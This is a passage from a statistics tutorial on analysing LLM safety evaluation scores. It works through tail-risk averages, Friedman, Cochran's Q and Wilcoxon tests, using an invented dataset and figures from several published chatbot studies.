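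Gemini and Qwen also have the same mean, although Qwen has twice as many answers at 3 or below. Qwen's additional 5s offset its low scores because the mean counts a step from 4 to 5 the same as a step from 3 to 4 or from 2 to 3. The dispute over averaging affects the ranking here, since Gemini comes out ahead if the lower steps count double and Qwen does if the top step counts double.

The counts don't establish that Gemini is safer than the others. The differences in safety scores were far from significant (p = 0.905), and a score of 3 meant generic safety advice, which is not necessarily harmful. Lowering the cut-off to count only scores of 2 or below leaves one answer each for Doubao and Qwen and none for the other three models. Evaluators should choose the cut-off before they see the scores.

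Fei and colleagues attribute the clustering partly to their single-question format, in which a chatbot can usually earn an acceptable score by recommending a doctor and avoiding specific prescriptions. They suggest that future studies measure more specific things, such as whether an answer includes the relevant warning signs, specifies when to seek care, or gives advice that could delay it. These measures would probably separate the chatbots better than a finer rating scale, because they would detect particular failures.

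A chatbot with high quality ratings can still give unsafe answers. In *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked five chatbots 44 questions about vitamin D deficiency in children. Doubao had the highest median for overall quality, 5 out of 5, and tied for the highest for empathy. It also gave the most unsafe answers, six of 44, compared with two for ChatGPT. That difference could easily be due to chance, since the five chatbots' safety rates did not differ significantly (p = 0.448). But the medians alone would not show that any answers were unsafe. Shi and colleagues also scored safety separately and reported a total of 20 unsafe answers out of 220.

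A safety report should give the number of answers at every score, the number below a cut-off fixed in advance, and a measure of how bad the worst answers were. Counts are more useful than percentages alone, because 5% of 20 prompts is a single answer. A count of zero doesn't show that a model never fails, particularly when there are few prompts.

### Averaging the worst cases

One way to measure a model's worst answers is to average only their scores. In the invented data, the lowest quarter of each model's scores covers three prompts and averages 3.67 for Model A, 3.33 for Model B and 1.67 for Model C. The three prompts may differ between models.

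Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, apply this idea to 11 models and 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three judge models rated every answer for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and factual unreliability. The ratings for each kind of harm were combined into a number h between 0 and 1, where higher is worse. The risk score for the answer is then

L = −Σ ln(1 − h),

summed over the four kinds of harm. The logarithm makes severe harm count disproportionately. An answer with h = 0.1 on all four has a risk of 0.42, while an answer with h = 0.9 on one and 0 on the rest has a risk of 2.30.

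The study's main statistic is Conditional Value at Risk, a term from finance, which here means a model's average risk over its worst 5% of prompts, or about 45 prompts. Six of the 11 models are shown here, with 95% confidence intervals for that average. Lower values indicate safer models.

| Model | Mean risk | Mean of worst 5% | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 | 1.69 | 1.31 to 2.00 |
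| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.45 | 3.78 | 3.30 to 4.25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 | 3.50 | 3.15 to 3.83 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.21 | 5.29 | 4.95 to 5.61 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 1.30 | 5.73 | 5.11 to 6.49 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.15 | 8.40 | 6.89 to 10.17 |

Abhishek and colleagues' worst-case figures don't support their conclusion that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in their worst cases or in how much their risk varies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro have nearly the same mean, and their worst-case averages differ by only 8%. Ranking all 11 models by the worst 5% instead of by the mean only swaps these two. Gpt-oss-120b ranks seventh and DeepSeek-Chat eighth on both measures, although the paper presents them as a pair whose order flips.

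On these prompts, the mean was a good guide to the worst cases. It may not be in other evaluations, and checking requires calculating both. The worst-case figure is less precise because it is calculated from so few prompts. For Llama 3.1 405B, the width of its interval is 39% of the estimate, compared with 15% for the mean.

The dispute over ordinal scores also applies to tail averages. Abhishek and colleagues assumed equal steps when they converted the judges' severity ratings from a ten-point scale, and a different spacing would produce different averages. Counting the answers below a cut-off doesn't require this assumption, but it treats all of those answers as equally bad.

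### What the spread measures

An SD is hard to interpret unless the report states what varied. The SDs in the invented dataset measure variation across prompts. Model C answered each prompt only once, so its SD of 1.13 doesn't show how much its scores would vary if it answered the same prompt repeatedly. It may handle some requests well and others badly every time.

Measuring a model's consistency requires running the same prompt several times. If Model A answered prompt 12 five times and scored 3, 5, 3, 4 and 5, its SD across those runs would be 1.0. The thyroid, nutrition and vitamin D studies each used one answer per question, so their data cannot show whether a chatbot's scores varied because it was inconsistent or because some questions were harder.

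The nutrition study shows how strongly failures can depend on the question. *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses* reports that all 47 potentially harmful answers came from 14 of the 58 questions. About two-thirds of the answers to those 14 questions were potentially harmful. Doubao gave 14 such answers, one to each of these questions, so the other four chatbots failed only where Doubao did too. Much of the spread in each chatbot's scores therefore reflects which questions the researchers included.

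Abhishek and colleagues estimated that differences between prompts accounted for 25.8% of the variation in risk and differences between models for 13.9%. The remaining 60.3% combines run-to-run randomness with the effect of some prompts being hard for some models and easy for others. These two sources can't be separated with only one answer from each model per prompt.

The SD across themes is calculated from one average per theme. Model A's theme averages are 4.75, 4.50 and 4.25, with an SD of 0.25. Each average is based on only four prompts, so chance alone would produce an SD of about 0.67 / √4 = 0.34 if the themes were equally difficult. The observed SD is smaller than that, so A's results give no sign that it is weaker on one kind of risk than another.

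The standard error is a different quantity again. It estimates how much the mean would vary if the evaluators drew a new set of similar prompts:

SE = SD / √n

The standard error is 0.19 for Models A and B and 0.33 for Model C. Quadrupling the number of prompts would roughly halve the standard error but leave the SD about the same, because the answers would be just as varied. Model A's scores can be described as "4.50 ± 0.67" using the SD or "4.50 ± 0.19" using the standard error, so a report that uses "±" has to state which quantity follows it.

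### Why separate error bars are a poor guide to a difference

When two models are scored on the same prompts, neither model's SD measures the covariance between their scores. Readers often compare the models by checking whether their error bars overlap, which ignores this covariance.

Model A leads Model B by 0.42 points on average. The SD of the twelve differences is 0.90, which makes the lead 1.6 standard errors. Matching B's scores to different prompts could change this SD without changing the average lead or any figure in the first table. If B's lowest scores fell on the prompts where A also did worst, the SD would drop to 0.51 and the lead would be 2.8 standard errors. If they fell where A did best, the SD would rise to 1.24 and the lead would be 1.2 standard errors.

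Abhishek and colleagues recognise the problem and compare models by resampling. They draw 901 prompts at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and calculate the difference between two models' scores on those prompts. After 10,000 draws, they treat the two models as distinguishable if the middle 95% of the differences excludes zero. Each draw uses the same prompts for both models, so their scores stay matched by prompt.

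In the worst-case results, the separate confidence intervals overlap for 14 of the 55 pairs of models, but only 11 pairs show no detectable difference in the matched comparison. At least three pairs therefore differed detectably even though their intervals overlapped.

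## Running the Friedman test

The Friedman test checks whether some models tend to rank above others on the same prompts. It ranks the models on each prompt, then adds up each model's ranks. If the models are equally safe, their ranks on each prompt depend only on chance, so the sums should be close together.

### The null hypothesis and the assumptions

The null hypothesis is that, within each prompt, every ordering of the models is equally likely. With three models, each of the six possible orderings would have a probability of 1/6. Quade (1979), in *Using Weighted Rankings in the Analysis of Complete Blocks*, gives a version that also covers ties, in which the scores within a block (here, a prompt) are "interchangeable", meaning that swapping the models' labels would leave all the probabilities the same. The prompts don't have to be equally hard, because a prompt that lowers every model's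 score by the same amount doesn't change their order.

Besides a complete table, the test needs scores that have a meaningful order, though only within each prompt. An evaluator could score the self-harm prompts from 1 to 5 and the dosing prompts from 0 to 10, and the ranks would still be valid.

The prompts must also be independent of one another. Safety datasets probably violate this assumption more often than any other, because evaluators like to write several versions of one request. Suppose the invented dataset had also contained a paraphrase of each of its twelve prompts, and every model had scored the same on the paraphrase as on the original. The test statistic would double, and its p-value would fall from about 0.0009 to less than 0.000001, even though the paraphrases added no information. Evaluators who have several versions of a request should average each model's scores across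 them and enter the request once.

### Working through the invented dataset

The table gives each model's rank on each prompt, from 1 for the least safe answer to 3 for the safest, with average ranks for ties.

| Prompt | Scores (A, B, C) | Rank of A | Rank of B | Rank of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 4, 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 5, 5, 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 4, 4, 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 5, 3, 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
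| 5 | 4, 4, 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 5, 4, 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 4, 5, 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 8 | 5, 4, 4 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 5, 5, 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 4, 3, 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 11 | 5, 4, 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 12 | 3, 4, 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **Rank sum** | | **31** | **25.5** | **15.5** |

Each row adds up to 6, so the three sums must add up to 72, which is a useful check. Under the null hypothesis, each model's expected sum is 24. The Friedman statistic, Q, measures how far the actual sums are from that. With n prompts, k models and R for a model's rank sum,

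Q = 12 / (nk(k + 1)) × ΣR² − 3n(k + 1)

Q = 12 / (12 × 3 × 4) × (31² + 25.5² + 15.5²) − 3 × 12 × 4 = 10.29.

This formula assumes that there are no ties. Ties leave less room for the rank sums to differ, so the same sums are stronger evidence when there are many of them. The correction divides Q by

1 − Σ(t³ − t) / (n(k³ − k)),

where t is the number of models in each tied group. Five prompts have a two-way tie, which contributes 2³ − 2 = 6 each, and two have a three-way tie, which contributes 24 each. The total is 78, the divisor is 1 − 78/288 = 0.729, and the corrected Q is 14.11.

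The chi-squared distribution with k − 1 = 2 degrees of freedom gives p = 0.0009, compared with p = 0.006 without the correction. Deleting prompts 5 and 9, on which all three models tied, would not change the corrected Q of 14.11.

The tie correction is easy to miss. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006), a standard reference for machine-learning researchers, gives only the uncorrected formula. Its worked example compares four algorithms on 14 datasets, with ties on four of them, and reports a Friedman statistic of 9.28, but the corrected value is about 10.2. Safety scores on a five-point scale have far more ties, so a hand calculation with the uncorrected formula can badly understate the evidence. Python's SciPy library applies the correction automatically.

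### Chi-squared, F and exact p-values

The chi-squared distribution is only an approximation, and Iman and Davenport (1980) called it grossly inaccurate for most of the commonly used combinations of blocks and conditions. Their alternative converts Q into an F statistic:

F = (n − 1)Q / (n(k − 1) − Q)

F = 11 × 14.11 / (24 − 14.11) = 15.7,

with k − 1 = 2 and (n − 1)(k − 1) = 22 degrees of freedom. This is the same F that an ordinary analysis of variance would give if the ranks replaced the scores.

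With twelve prompts, the p-value can also be calculated exactly. Under the null hypothesis, every arrangement of a prompt's scores among the models is equally likely. The five prompts without ties have six arrangements each, the five with a two-way tie have three each, and the other two have one each. That makes 6⁵ × 3⁵ = 1,889,568 equally likely tables. Q is at least 14.11 in 342 of them, so p = 342 / 1,889,568 = 0.00018.

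| Method | p-value |
|---|---|
| Chi-squared, ties ignored | 0.006 |
| Chi-squared, corrected for ties | 0.0009 |
| Iman-Davenport F | 0.00006 |
| Exact count | 0.0002 |

The corrected chi-squared p-value is nearly five times too large, and the F version is about three times too small. Both errors are in the usual direction. Jan and Shieh (2025), in *An improved nonparametric test and sample size procedures*, compared the approximations with exact critical values for three to eight blocks and by simulation for up to 20 blocks. With four or five conditions, the chi-squared version was generally conservative and the F version slightly liberal, though the F version came closer to the correct error rate. With three conditions there was no clear pattern. They propose a different F statistic that is more accurate, and on the invented data it gives p = 0.0003, which agrees with the exact value.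 Their derivation assumes no ties, so the agreement may be partly luck.

None of this changes the verdict on the invented data, but it can when a result is near the threshold. Jan and Shieh reanalyse an old experiment on five levels of potash fertiliser in three blocks, where Q = 8.8. The chi-squared approximation gives p = 0.066 and the Iman-Davenport version gives p = 0.020. The University of York's *Upper Critical Values for the Friedman Test* lists the exact 5% critical value for five conditions and three blocks as 8.533, so the chi-squared test missed a significant result. The chi-squared p-value is usually too large, so a small one is fairly safe to believe, but one just above the threshold needs recalculating when there are only a few prompts.

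The distribution of Q approaches chi-squared as the number of prompts grows, whatever the number of models. For three models on 50 prompts, the exact 5% critical value in the York table is 6.04, compared with 5.99 from the chi-squared distribution. Demšar's rule of thumb is to use the approximation with more than 10 prompts and more than five models, and the rule in SciPy's documentation is more than 10 and more than six. The minimum numbers of models should not be taken literally, because they would rule out the chi-squared p-value for any comparison of three or four models, even on a thousand prompts, and Jan and Shieh found that the approximation got worse with more models.

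The caution is justified when there are few prompts. SciPy's tutorial *Friedman test for repeated samples* breaks the library's rule by using the chi-squared p-value for seven students whose pulse was measured on three occasions. That p-value is 0.0051, while an exact count gives 762 / 279,936 = 0.0027.

The F version also fails when every block ranks the conditions identically, because its denominator becomes zero. This happens in the invented data with the three themes as blocks, where Q = 6 and the order is always A, B, C. In this case IMSL, a commercial numerical library, reports the exact p-value, k!/(k!)ⁿ, which for this data is the 6/216 = 0.028 found earlier. The chi-squared approximation gives 0.050.

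An exact or permutation p-value is the better choice when there are only a dozen or two prompts, or many ties. Published exact tables assume no ties, so they don't suit most safety scores. When counting every possible arrangement of the scores is impractical, a computer can sample them by randomly shuffling the scores within each prompt, recalculating Q, and repeating this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a Q at least as large as the real one, after adding 1 to both the count and the total so that the result is never zero. A sample of 10,000 shuffles is enough to decide whether p is below 0.05. With the invented data, only about two of those shuffles would have a Q that large, so a precise estimate of p needs several hundred thousand.

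### Kendall's W and the size of the disagreement

Q grows with the number of prompts, so it can't serve as a measure of how much the models differ. Kendall's W removes this dependence by dividing Q by its largest possible value:

W = Q / (n(k − 1)) = 14.11 / 24 = 0.59.

W is 1 if the models rank in the same order on every prompt and 0 if their rank sums are all equal. In the invented data, the rankings are fairly similar across prompts, mostly because Model C is hardly ever ahead.

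A large evaluation can produce a very small p-value from much weaker agreement. Abhishek and colleagues ran a Friedman test on the risk scores of 11 models on 901 prompts and found Q = 1629.91 with 10 degrees of freedom. The p-value was too small for their software to distinguish from zero, but W was only 0.18 (1629.91 / 9,010). With that many prompts and models, Q would be significant at the 5% level even with a W of about 0.002.

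The models were ranked from 1 (safest) to 11 (riskiest), so a model no different from the rest would average 6. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the safest, with an average rank of 4.13, and Llama 3.1 405B was the riskiest, with 8.27. Claude's average means that a randomly chosen rival was safer about 31% of the time, counting ties as half. The evidence that the models differ is conclusive, but a user who chose the safest model overall would still often have received a safer answer from another model.

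The table below gives W for this study and others with published Friedman results. W is calculated from the reported Q for all but the first and last.

| Comparison | Blocks | Conditions | Q | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented dataset | 12 prompts | 3 models | 14.11 | 0.59 |
| Lau and colleagues, importance of themes | 11 models | 5 themes | 31.54 | 0.72 |
| Wang and colleagues, risks in conversation | 13 models | 10 types of risk | 52.99 | 0.45 |
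| Abhishek and colleagues, social harm | 901 prompts | 11 models | 1629.91 | 0.18 |

The study with the highest Q has the lowest W. The W values aren't quite comparable, though, because Lau's and Wang's teams averaged many scores before ranking, while Abhishek and colleagues ranked single answers. Averaging removes noise, which tends to raise W.

W also depends on how many easy prompts the evaluators included. Suppose they added 88 prompts to the invented dataset and all three models scored 5 on every one. Q and its chi-squared p-value would not change, but W would fall from 0.59 to 14.11 / 200 = 0.07. The lower value describes the larger set reasonably well, since the choice of model rarely matters there, but it is a poor guide to the prompts on which the models differ. A report that gives W should therefore also give the number of prompts on which every model tied. Ties were common in Abhishek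 and colleagues' data too. Their average ranks imply an uncorrected Q of about 1,288, so the tie correction raised it by roughly a quarter.

### What a significant result leaves open

A significant result is evidence that at least one condition tends to give larger values than at least one other, which is how StatsDirect, a statistics package, defines the alternative hypothesis. The invented data therefore provide strong evidence that the three models are not all equally safe, but the test doesn't identify which ones differ. The rank sums suggest that C is behind A and B, but they don't make clear whether A is ahead of B.

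A significant result also does not mean that the medians differ, although textbooks and software guides sometimes describe it that way. Suppose three models score 5, 4 and 3 on each of five prompts, and all score 4 on another seven. Every model then has a median of 4, but Q is 10.0 and the exact p-value is 6 / 6⁵ = 0.0008, because the models rank in the same order on all five prompts where their scores differ.

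A non-significant result can also be misleading. The test depends only on differences between the rank sums, so a model's strengths on some prompts can cancel out its weaknesses on others. If, across twelve prompts, one model is the safest on six and the least safe on the other six, a second is always in the middle, and a third is the reverse of the first, then all three rank sums are 24 and Q is zero. Yet the first and third models could be dangerous on opposite kinds of request. When the themes differ a lot, evaluators should look at the scores within each theme, whether or not the omnibus test is significant.

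### What ranking discards

Ranks don't reflect the size of the gap between scores. In the invented data, Model C has the lowest score outright on seven prompts. If it had scored 1 on all seven, its average would have fallen from 3.00 to 2.17, and it would have given seven dangerous answers instead of one. But the ranks, Q, W and the p-value would all have been the same. A Friedman test on its own can't distinguish a model that is regularly a little worse than the others from one that is regularly dangerous.

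With only two models, the ranks show only which model did better on each prompt, so the Friedman test becomes a sign test. For A and B, the corrected Q is 2.0 and p = 0.157, the same as the plain normal approximation to the sign test.

Quade's test takes the size of the differences into account for three or more models, as the Wilcoxon test does for two. It ranks the prompts by the range of their scores, from narrowest to widest, and multiplies the models' ranks on each prompt by that prompt's place in the order. In Quade's example, with three conditions and seven blocks, one condition came last in six blocks and first in the other. The Friedman test gave an exact p-value of 0.051. The block where that condition came first had the narrowest range, so it received the least weight in Quade's test, which gave p = 0.005.

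The weighting doesn't always help. In the invented data, prompt 11, with scores from 1 to 5, counts three times as much as prompt 2, with scores of 4 and 5, but F is 12.4, lower than the 15.7 from the ordinary ranks. Quade's test also assumes that a gap of two points on one prompt is larger than a gap of one point on another, which the Friedman test does not. Quade warns against the method if some blocks are noisier than others. This could well be true of safety prompts, since a prompt with widely different scores may be one that every model answers erratically.

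### Repeated-measures ANOVA, and choosing by a normality test

Repeated-measures ANOVA is the parametric counterpart of the Friedman test. It also treats prompts as blocks, but it works with the scores themselves. It splits their variation into a part between models, a part between prompts, and a remainder that serves as the noise. For the invented data, the sums of squares are 14.39, 11.64 and 12.28. Dividing the first by its 2 degrees of freedom and the last by its 22 gives

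F = (14.39 / 2) / (12.28 / 22) = 12.9,

with p = 0.0002, almost exactly the permutation p-value of the Friedman test.

This ANOVA assumes roughly normal errors and sphericity, which means that the differences between two models' scores have the same variance for every pair of models. These variances are 0.81 for A and B, 1.36 for A and C, and 1.17 for B and C. They are close enough that p stays below 0.001 after the usual correction, which reduces the degrees of freedom. Demšar considers sphericity the more important assumption and sees no reason to expect it when comparing learning algorithms. Sphericity is also doubtful for safety scores, because the scores of a model that nearly always gets a 5 vary much less than those of a model with mixed results.

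In practice, Friedman's test and ANOVA usually agree. Demšar reproduces a comparison of the two that Friedman published in 1940, covering 56 datasets. At the 5% level, both tests found a difference in 22 datasets and neither did in 28. Friedman's test alone found a difference in 4, and ANOVA alone in 2. The datasets came from other fields, and their values had no particular tendency to cluster at one end of a scale, so the tests may agree less often on safety scores.

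Some researchers choose between the two based on their data. *The Supportiveness-Safety Tradeoff in LLM Well-Being Agents* (Lalwani and Salam, 2026) studied whether telling a chatbot to be supportive makes it less safe. Six models answered 80 invented messages describing unhealthy behaviour, such as heavy drinking or avoiding all company. Each model answered every message under three system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. One prompt was empty, one asked for a supportive and friendly companion, and one asked the model to validate the user's feelings strongly. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, scored the 1,440 answers. The researchers averaged the six models' safety scores for each message under each prompt, so the messages were the blocks and the system prompts were the conditions.

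They then ran a Shapiro-Wilk test, which checks whether data depart from a normal curve, on the scores under each system prompt. If all three passed, they used repeated-measures ANOVA, and otherwise the Friedman test. For all 80 messages together this led to a Friedman test with Q = 77.01 and W = 0.48. Safety was lower under the strongly validating prompt than under either of the others. But the four kinds of message, with 20 each, ended up with different tests:

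| Kind of message | Test | Result | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic and work stress | ANOVA | F = 31.12 | 0.62 |
| Body image and eating disorders | ANOVA | F = 8.85 | 0.32 |
| Loneliness and social isolation | Friedman | Q = 24.48 | 0.61 |
| Substance use | Friedman | Q = 24.83 | 0.62 |

An F of 31.12 and a Q of 24.48 can't be compared directly, so the last column converts both to the share of the variation within messages that the system prompt accounts for, calculated from the published statistics. For the Friedman test, this share is W. The shares are still not fully comparable, because two describe variation in scores and two describe variation in ranks.

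The normality check is also a poor guide to which test is needed. Demšar points out that such checks have little power in small samples, which is where ANOVA most needs normal data. A clearly lopsided set of scores from 20 messages can pass, while with thousands of messages the check would reject departures too small to harm ANOVA. Running it three times at the 5% level gives up to a 15% chance of rejecting at least one condition even if all three are normal. It also tests the wrong quantity, because repeated-measures ANOVA depends on the differences between conditions, which cancel out the difficulty of each message. Lalwani and Salam also describe no check of sphericity.

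The main finding still holds, because the drop in safety was large and appeared in all four kinds of message. The choice of test would matter more for a result near the significance threshold, where it could change the conclusion. Choosing the test in advance, based on the type of score, is simpler and safer. An evaluator who has doubts can run both tests and report both results.

In the same study, a Friedman test on Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone found that safety differed between the system prompts (Q = 10.13, p = 0.006), but none of the follow-up pairwise comparisons was significant after correction. Demšar attributes such cases to the lower power of the follow-up tests and allows only the conclusion that some difference exists. Lalwani and Salam group Claude with MiniMax-M2 as models that stayed safe under all three prompts. Their high scores support that description, but only MiniMax showed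 no detectable change (Q = 2.41, p = 0.30). Claude's scores did change, though its W of 0.06 shows that the change was inconsistent from one message to the next.

### Cochran's Q for safe-or-unsafe scores

The null hypothesis of Cochran's Q, as the documentation of statsmodels, another Python library, puts it, is that the probability of success is the same for every group. Code a safe answer as 1 and an unsafe one as 0. With C for the number of safe answers from each model, L for the number of safe answers to each prompt, and N for the total,

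Q = (k − 1)(kΣC² − N²) / (kN − ΣL²).

Suppose the evaluators of the invented dataset had decided beforehand to call scores of 4 and 5 safe. Model A then has 11 safe answers, B has 10 and C has 4, so N = 25 and ΣC² = 237. All three models are safe on four prompts, two are safe on five, and one is safe on three, so ΣL² = 4 × 9 + 5 × 4 + 3 × 1 = 59. Therefore

Q = 2 × (3 × 237 − 25²) / (3 × 25 − 59) = 172 / 16 = 10.75.

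The chi-squared distribution with 2 degrees of freedom gives p = 0.005, and an exact count gives p = 24 / 6,561 = 0.004. The four prompts that every model answered safely do not affect the test statistic, so the result depends only on the other eight.

Cochran's Q is the tie-corrected Friedman statistic applied to zeros and ones. Entering the binary scores in a Friedman test also gives 10.75, so software that offers either test is enough. With two models, Cochran's Q reduces to McNemar's test.

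Reducing the five-point scale to two categories weakened the evidence, raising the exact p-value from 0.0002 to 0.004, because the binary scores no longer distinguish a 5 from a 4 or a 3 from a 1. The binary test is more practical because it tests whether the models differ in how often they give an unacceptable answer, but its result depends on the cut-off. If only scores of 1 and 2 counted as unsafe, Models A and B would have no unsafe answers and C would have four. Q would then be 8.0, with a chi-squared p-value of 0.018 and an exact p-value of 3/81 = 0.037.

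## Comparing two models with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test

After a significant Friedman test, an analyst can use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to compare the models two at a time. The test accounts for the size of the gap between the two models' scores on each prompt, but only by rank.

### From differences to a p-value

The analyst subtracts one model's score from the other's on every prompt and drops the prompts where the difference is zero. The analyst then ranks the remaining differences by size, ignoring their signs. The smallest difference gets rank 1, and differences of equal size get the average of their ranks. Next, the analyst adds up the ranks of the positive and negative differences separately. If the models are equally safe, the two sums should be close.

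Models A and B tied on prompts 2, 3, 5 and 9, which leaves eight differences.

| Prompt | Model A | Model B | A − B | Rank of the size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | +1 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | +2 | 8 |
| 6 | 5 | 4 | +1 | 4 |
| 7 | 4 | 5 | −1 | 4 |
| 8 | 5 | 4 | +1 | 4 |
| 10 | 4 | 3 | +1 | 4 |
| 11 | 5 | 4 | +1 | 4 |
| 12 | 3 | 4 | −1 | 4 |

Seven differences have a size of 1, so they share ranks 1 to 7 and each gets the average rank of 4. The positive ranks add up to 28 and the negative ranks to 8.

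The p-value comes from flipping signs. As in the sign test, all 2⁸ = 256 patterns of signs would be equally likely if the two models were interchangeable. The negative sum is 8 or less in 30 of them: one pattern has no negative difference, seven have a single negative difference of size 1, 21 have two of those, and in one pattern only the two-point difference is negative. Another 30 patterns are just as lopsided in B's favour, so

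p = (30 + 30) / 256 = 0.234.

The other two comparisons are simpler because all the differences point the same way.

| | A and B | A and C | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins, losses, ties for the first model | 6, 2, 4 | 10, 0, 2 | 7, 0, 5 |
| Sum of positive ranks | 28 | 55 | 28 |
| Sum of negative ranks | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Exact p-value | 60/256 = 0.234 | 2/1,024 = 0.002 | 2/128 = 0.016 |

Before any correction for the three comparisons, the data are strong evidence that C is less safe than A and fairly strong evidence that it is less safe than B. They leave open whether A is safer than B.

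Counting sign patterns also assumes that the differences are independent. Lai and Li (2026), in *The Role of Prompt Language and Translation-Theory-Driven Prompts in Large Language Models*, compared four ways of asking GPT-5.2 to translate newspaper editorials from Spanish into Chinese. With 12 matched pairs of translations per comparison, a detailed brief scored higher than a bare instruction (8.66 against 7.84 out of 10, corrected p < 0.01). But the 12 pairs came from only four editorials, each translated with instructions in three languages. Averaging over the languages would leave four differences, which cannot produce a p-value below 2/16 = 0.125. The result is convincing evidence about those four editorials, but much weaker evidence about editorials in general.

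### Prompts on which the models tie

Frank Wilcoxon's original 1945 method drops zero differences before ranking. In 1959, John Pratt proposed ranking them with the other differences and then dropping them. The University of Minnesota's *General Instructions*, a set of course notes, defends Pratt's method by arguing that zero is the smallest possible difference and should therefore get the lowest rank.

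For A and B, Pratt's method gives the four zeros ranks 1 to 4. The one-point differences then get rank 8 each and the two-point difference gets rank 12, so the rank sums become 52 and 16. The exact p-value is still 60/256. The p-values for the other two pairs can't change either, because all the nonzero differences in each pair favour one model, and the p-value then depends only on the number of nonzero differences.

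Whether zeros are dropped or ranked can matter when the differences vary more in size. The mailing-list thread *The three routines in R that calculate the wilcoxon signed-rank test* gives Pratt's example of eleven pairs. Two differences are zero, three are small and negative, and six are larger and positive. Dropping the zeros first gives an exact p-value of 14/256 = 0.055, while ranking them gives 23/256 = 0.090. Ranking the zeros raises every other rank by two, which is a larger proportional increase for the small differences, and in this example the small differences go against the trend.

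Neither method is better in general. According to *Differentially Private Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing* (2019), Pratt's version has slightly more or slightly less power, depending on the effect. An evaluator should choose one before seeing the results, because safety scores produce many zeros.

Software adds a further complication, since programs also differ in how they calculate the p-value when several differences have the same size.

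| Software | Zeros | P-value when differences are tied |
|---|---|---|
| SciPy (Python) | Dropped by default; Pratt's method is an option | Exact for up to 13 prompts, then a normal approximation by default |
| R 4.6 | Dropped | Exact p-values available |
| R 4.7 (in development) | Kept for approximate p-values, following Pratt | Exact p-values available |
| JMP | Pratt's method | Exact for up to 20 prompts, then an approximation |

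The R entries reflect recent changes to how R handles ties and zeros. The mailing-list discussion *Inconsistencies in wilcox.test* quotes older versions' warning that R could not compute an exact p-value for tied data. The R Project (2025) then announced exact p-values for ties, and the release notes for *R v4.6.0* include the change. The R Project's development documentation describes the new treatment of zeros. JMP's *Wilcoxon Signed Rank Test* documents JMP's use of Pratt's method. SAS also drops zeros. PSIAIMS's *R vs SAS vs StatXact*, a comparison that predates R 4.6, found that p-values matched only between R and StatXact, so SAS is another source of disagreement.

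For A and B, the plain normal approximation gives p = 0.132. The usual half-point continuity correction raises this only to 0.152, still well below the exact 0.234. The correction is designed for a rank sum that can change by one point at a time, but with seven equal differences the sum changes in steps of four. SciPy's documentation warns that the approximation may also be inaccurate above SciPy's 13-prompt cut-off, and offers a permutation method that samples sign patterns at random. A report should therefore state whether the p-value is exact and name the software, its version and its treatment of zeros.

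Decimal scores, such as averages over several raters, can hide ties. Computers store most decimals inexactly, so two differences that should both be 0.05 may come out unequal in the seventeenth decimal place and receive different ranks. In SciPy's example with four pairs, this changes the p-value from 0.50 to 0.56. Rounding the differences to a few decimals before the test prevents the problem. Demšar warns against rounding to one or two decimals, because this creates ties that were not in the data and reduces the test's power.

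If two models tie on every prompt, there are no differences to test. In *ChatGPT models provide higher‐quality but lower‐readability responses than Google Gemini*, Skaik, Omoseni and colleagues (2025) had three surgeons rate answers to 21 questions about shoulder instability. Neither ChatGPT version cited any sources, so both always received the minimum score of 1 for sources, and the researchers reported "no difference" instead of a p-value. SciPy's normal approximation doesn't return a number in this case.

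### What the test assumes about the differences

Flipping signs is valid if the differences are symmetric around zero, so that A is as likely to score two points above B as two points below. Two interchangeable models always meet this condition, because swapping their labels reverses every sign. A small p-value is therefore sound evidence that the models are not interchangeable.

A small p-value from the Wilcoxon signed-rank test is stronger evidence that two models differ than of how they differ. If one model's scores are distributed like the other's plus a constant, the test detects that shift. But when the paired differences are asymmetric, it can also give a small p-value for two models with the same average score.

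Suppose two models, X and Y, answer 100 prompts. X scores 5 on 80 of them and 1 on the other 20. Y scores 4 on the first 80 and 5 on the last 20. Both average 4.20. X scores one point higher on 80 prompts, and those differences get an average rank of 40.5. Y scores four points higher on 20 prompts, with an average rank of 90.5. The rank sums are 3,240 for X and 1,810 for Y, and p is about 0.008. The test favours X even though it gave 20 dangerous answers, because ranking understates the size of those failures. A paired t-test compares the averages, so it would find no difference.

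Urbano (2026), in *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test*, argues from this weakness that researchers who compare search engines should abandon the method. He simulated differences with a true average of zero and counted how often each test reported a difference at the 5% level. Both tests did well with heavy tails, multiple peaks or a coarse scale, except in samples of five. With an asymmetric distribution, the signed-rank test got worse as the sample grew:

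| Differences per sample | Paired t-test | Signed-rank test |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.4% | 0% |
| 50 | 5.6% | 11.7% |
| 500 | 5.2% | 62.9% |
| 5,000 | 5.0% | 100% |

The zero in the first row occurs because five differences can't produce a two-sided p-value below 2/32 = 0.063, not because the test is accurate. More data do not help because the test is correctly detecting the asymmetry, which it will always find with enough data. Urbano also measured 53,703 pairs of real search systems and found that the differences were usually asymmetric.

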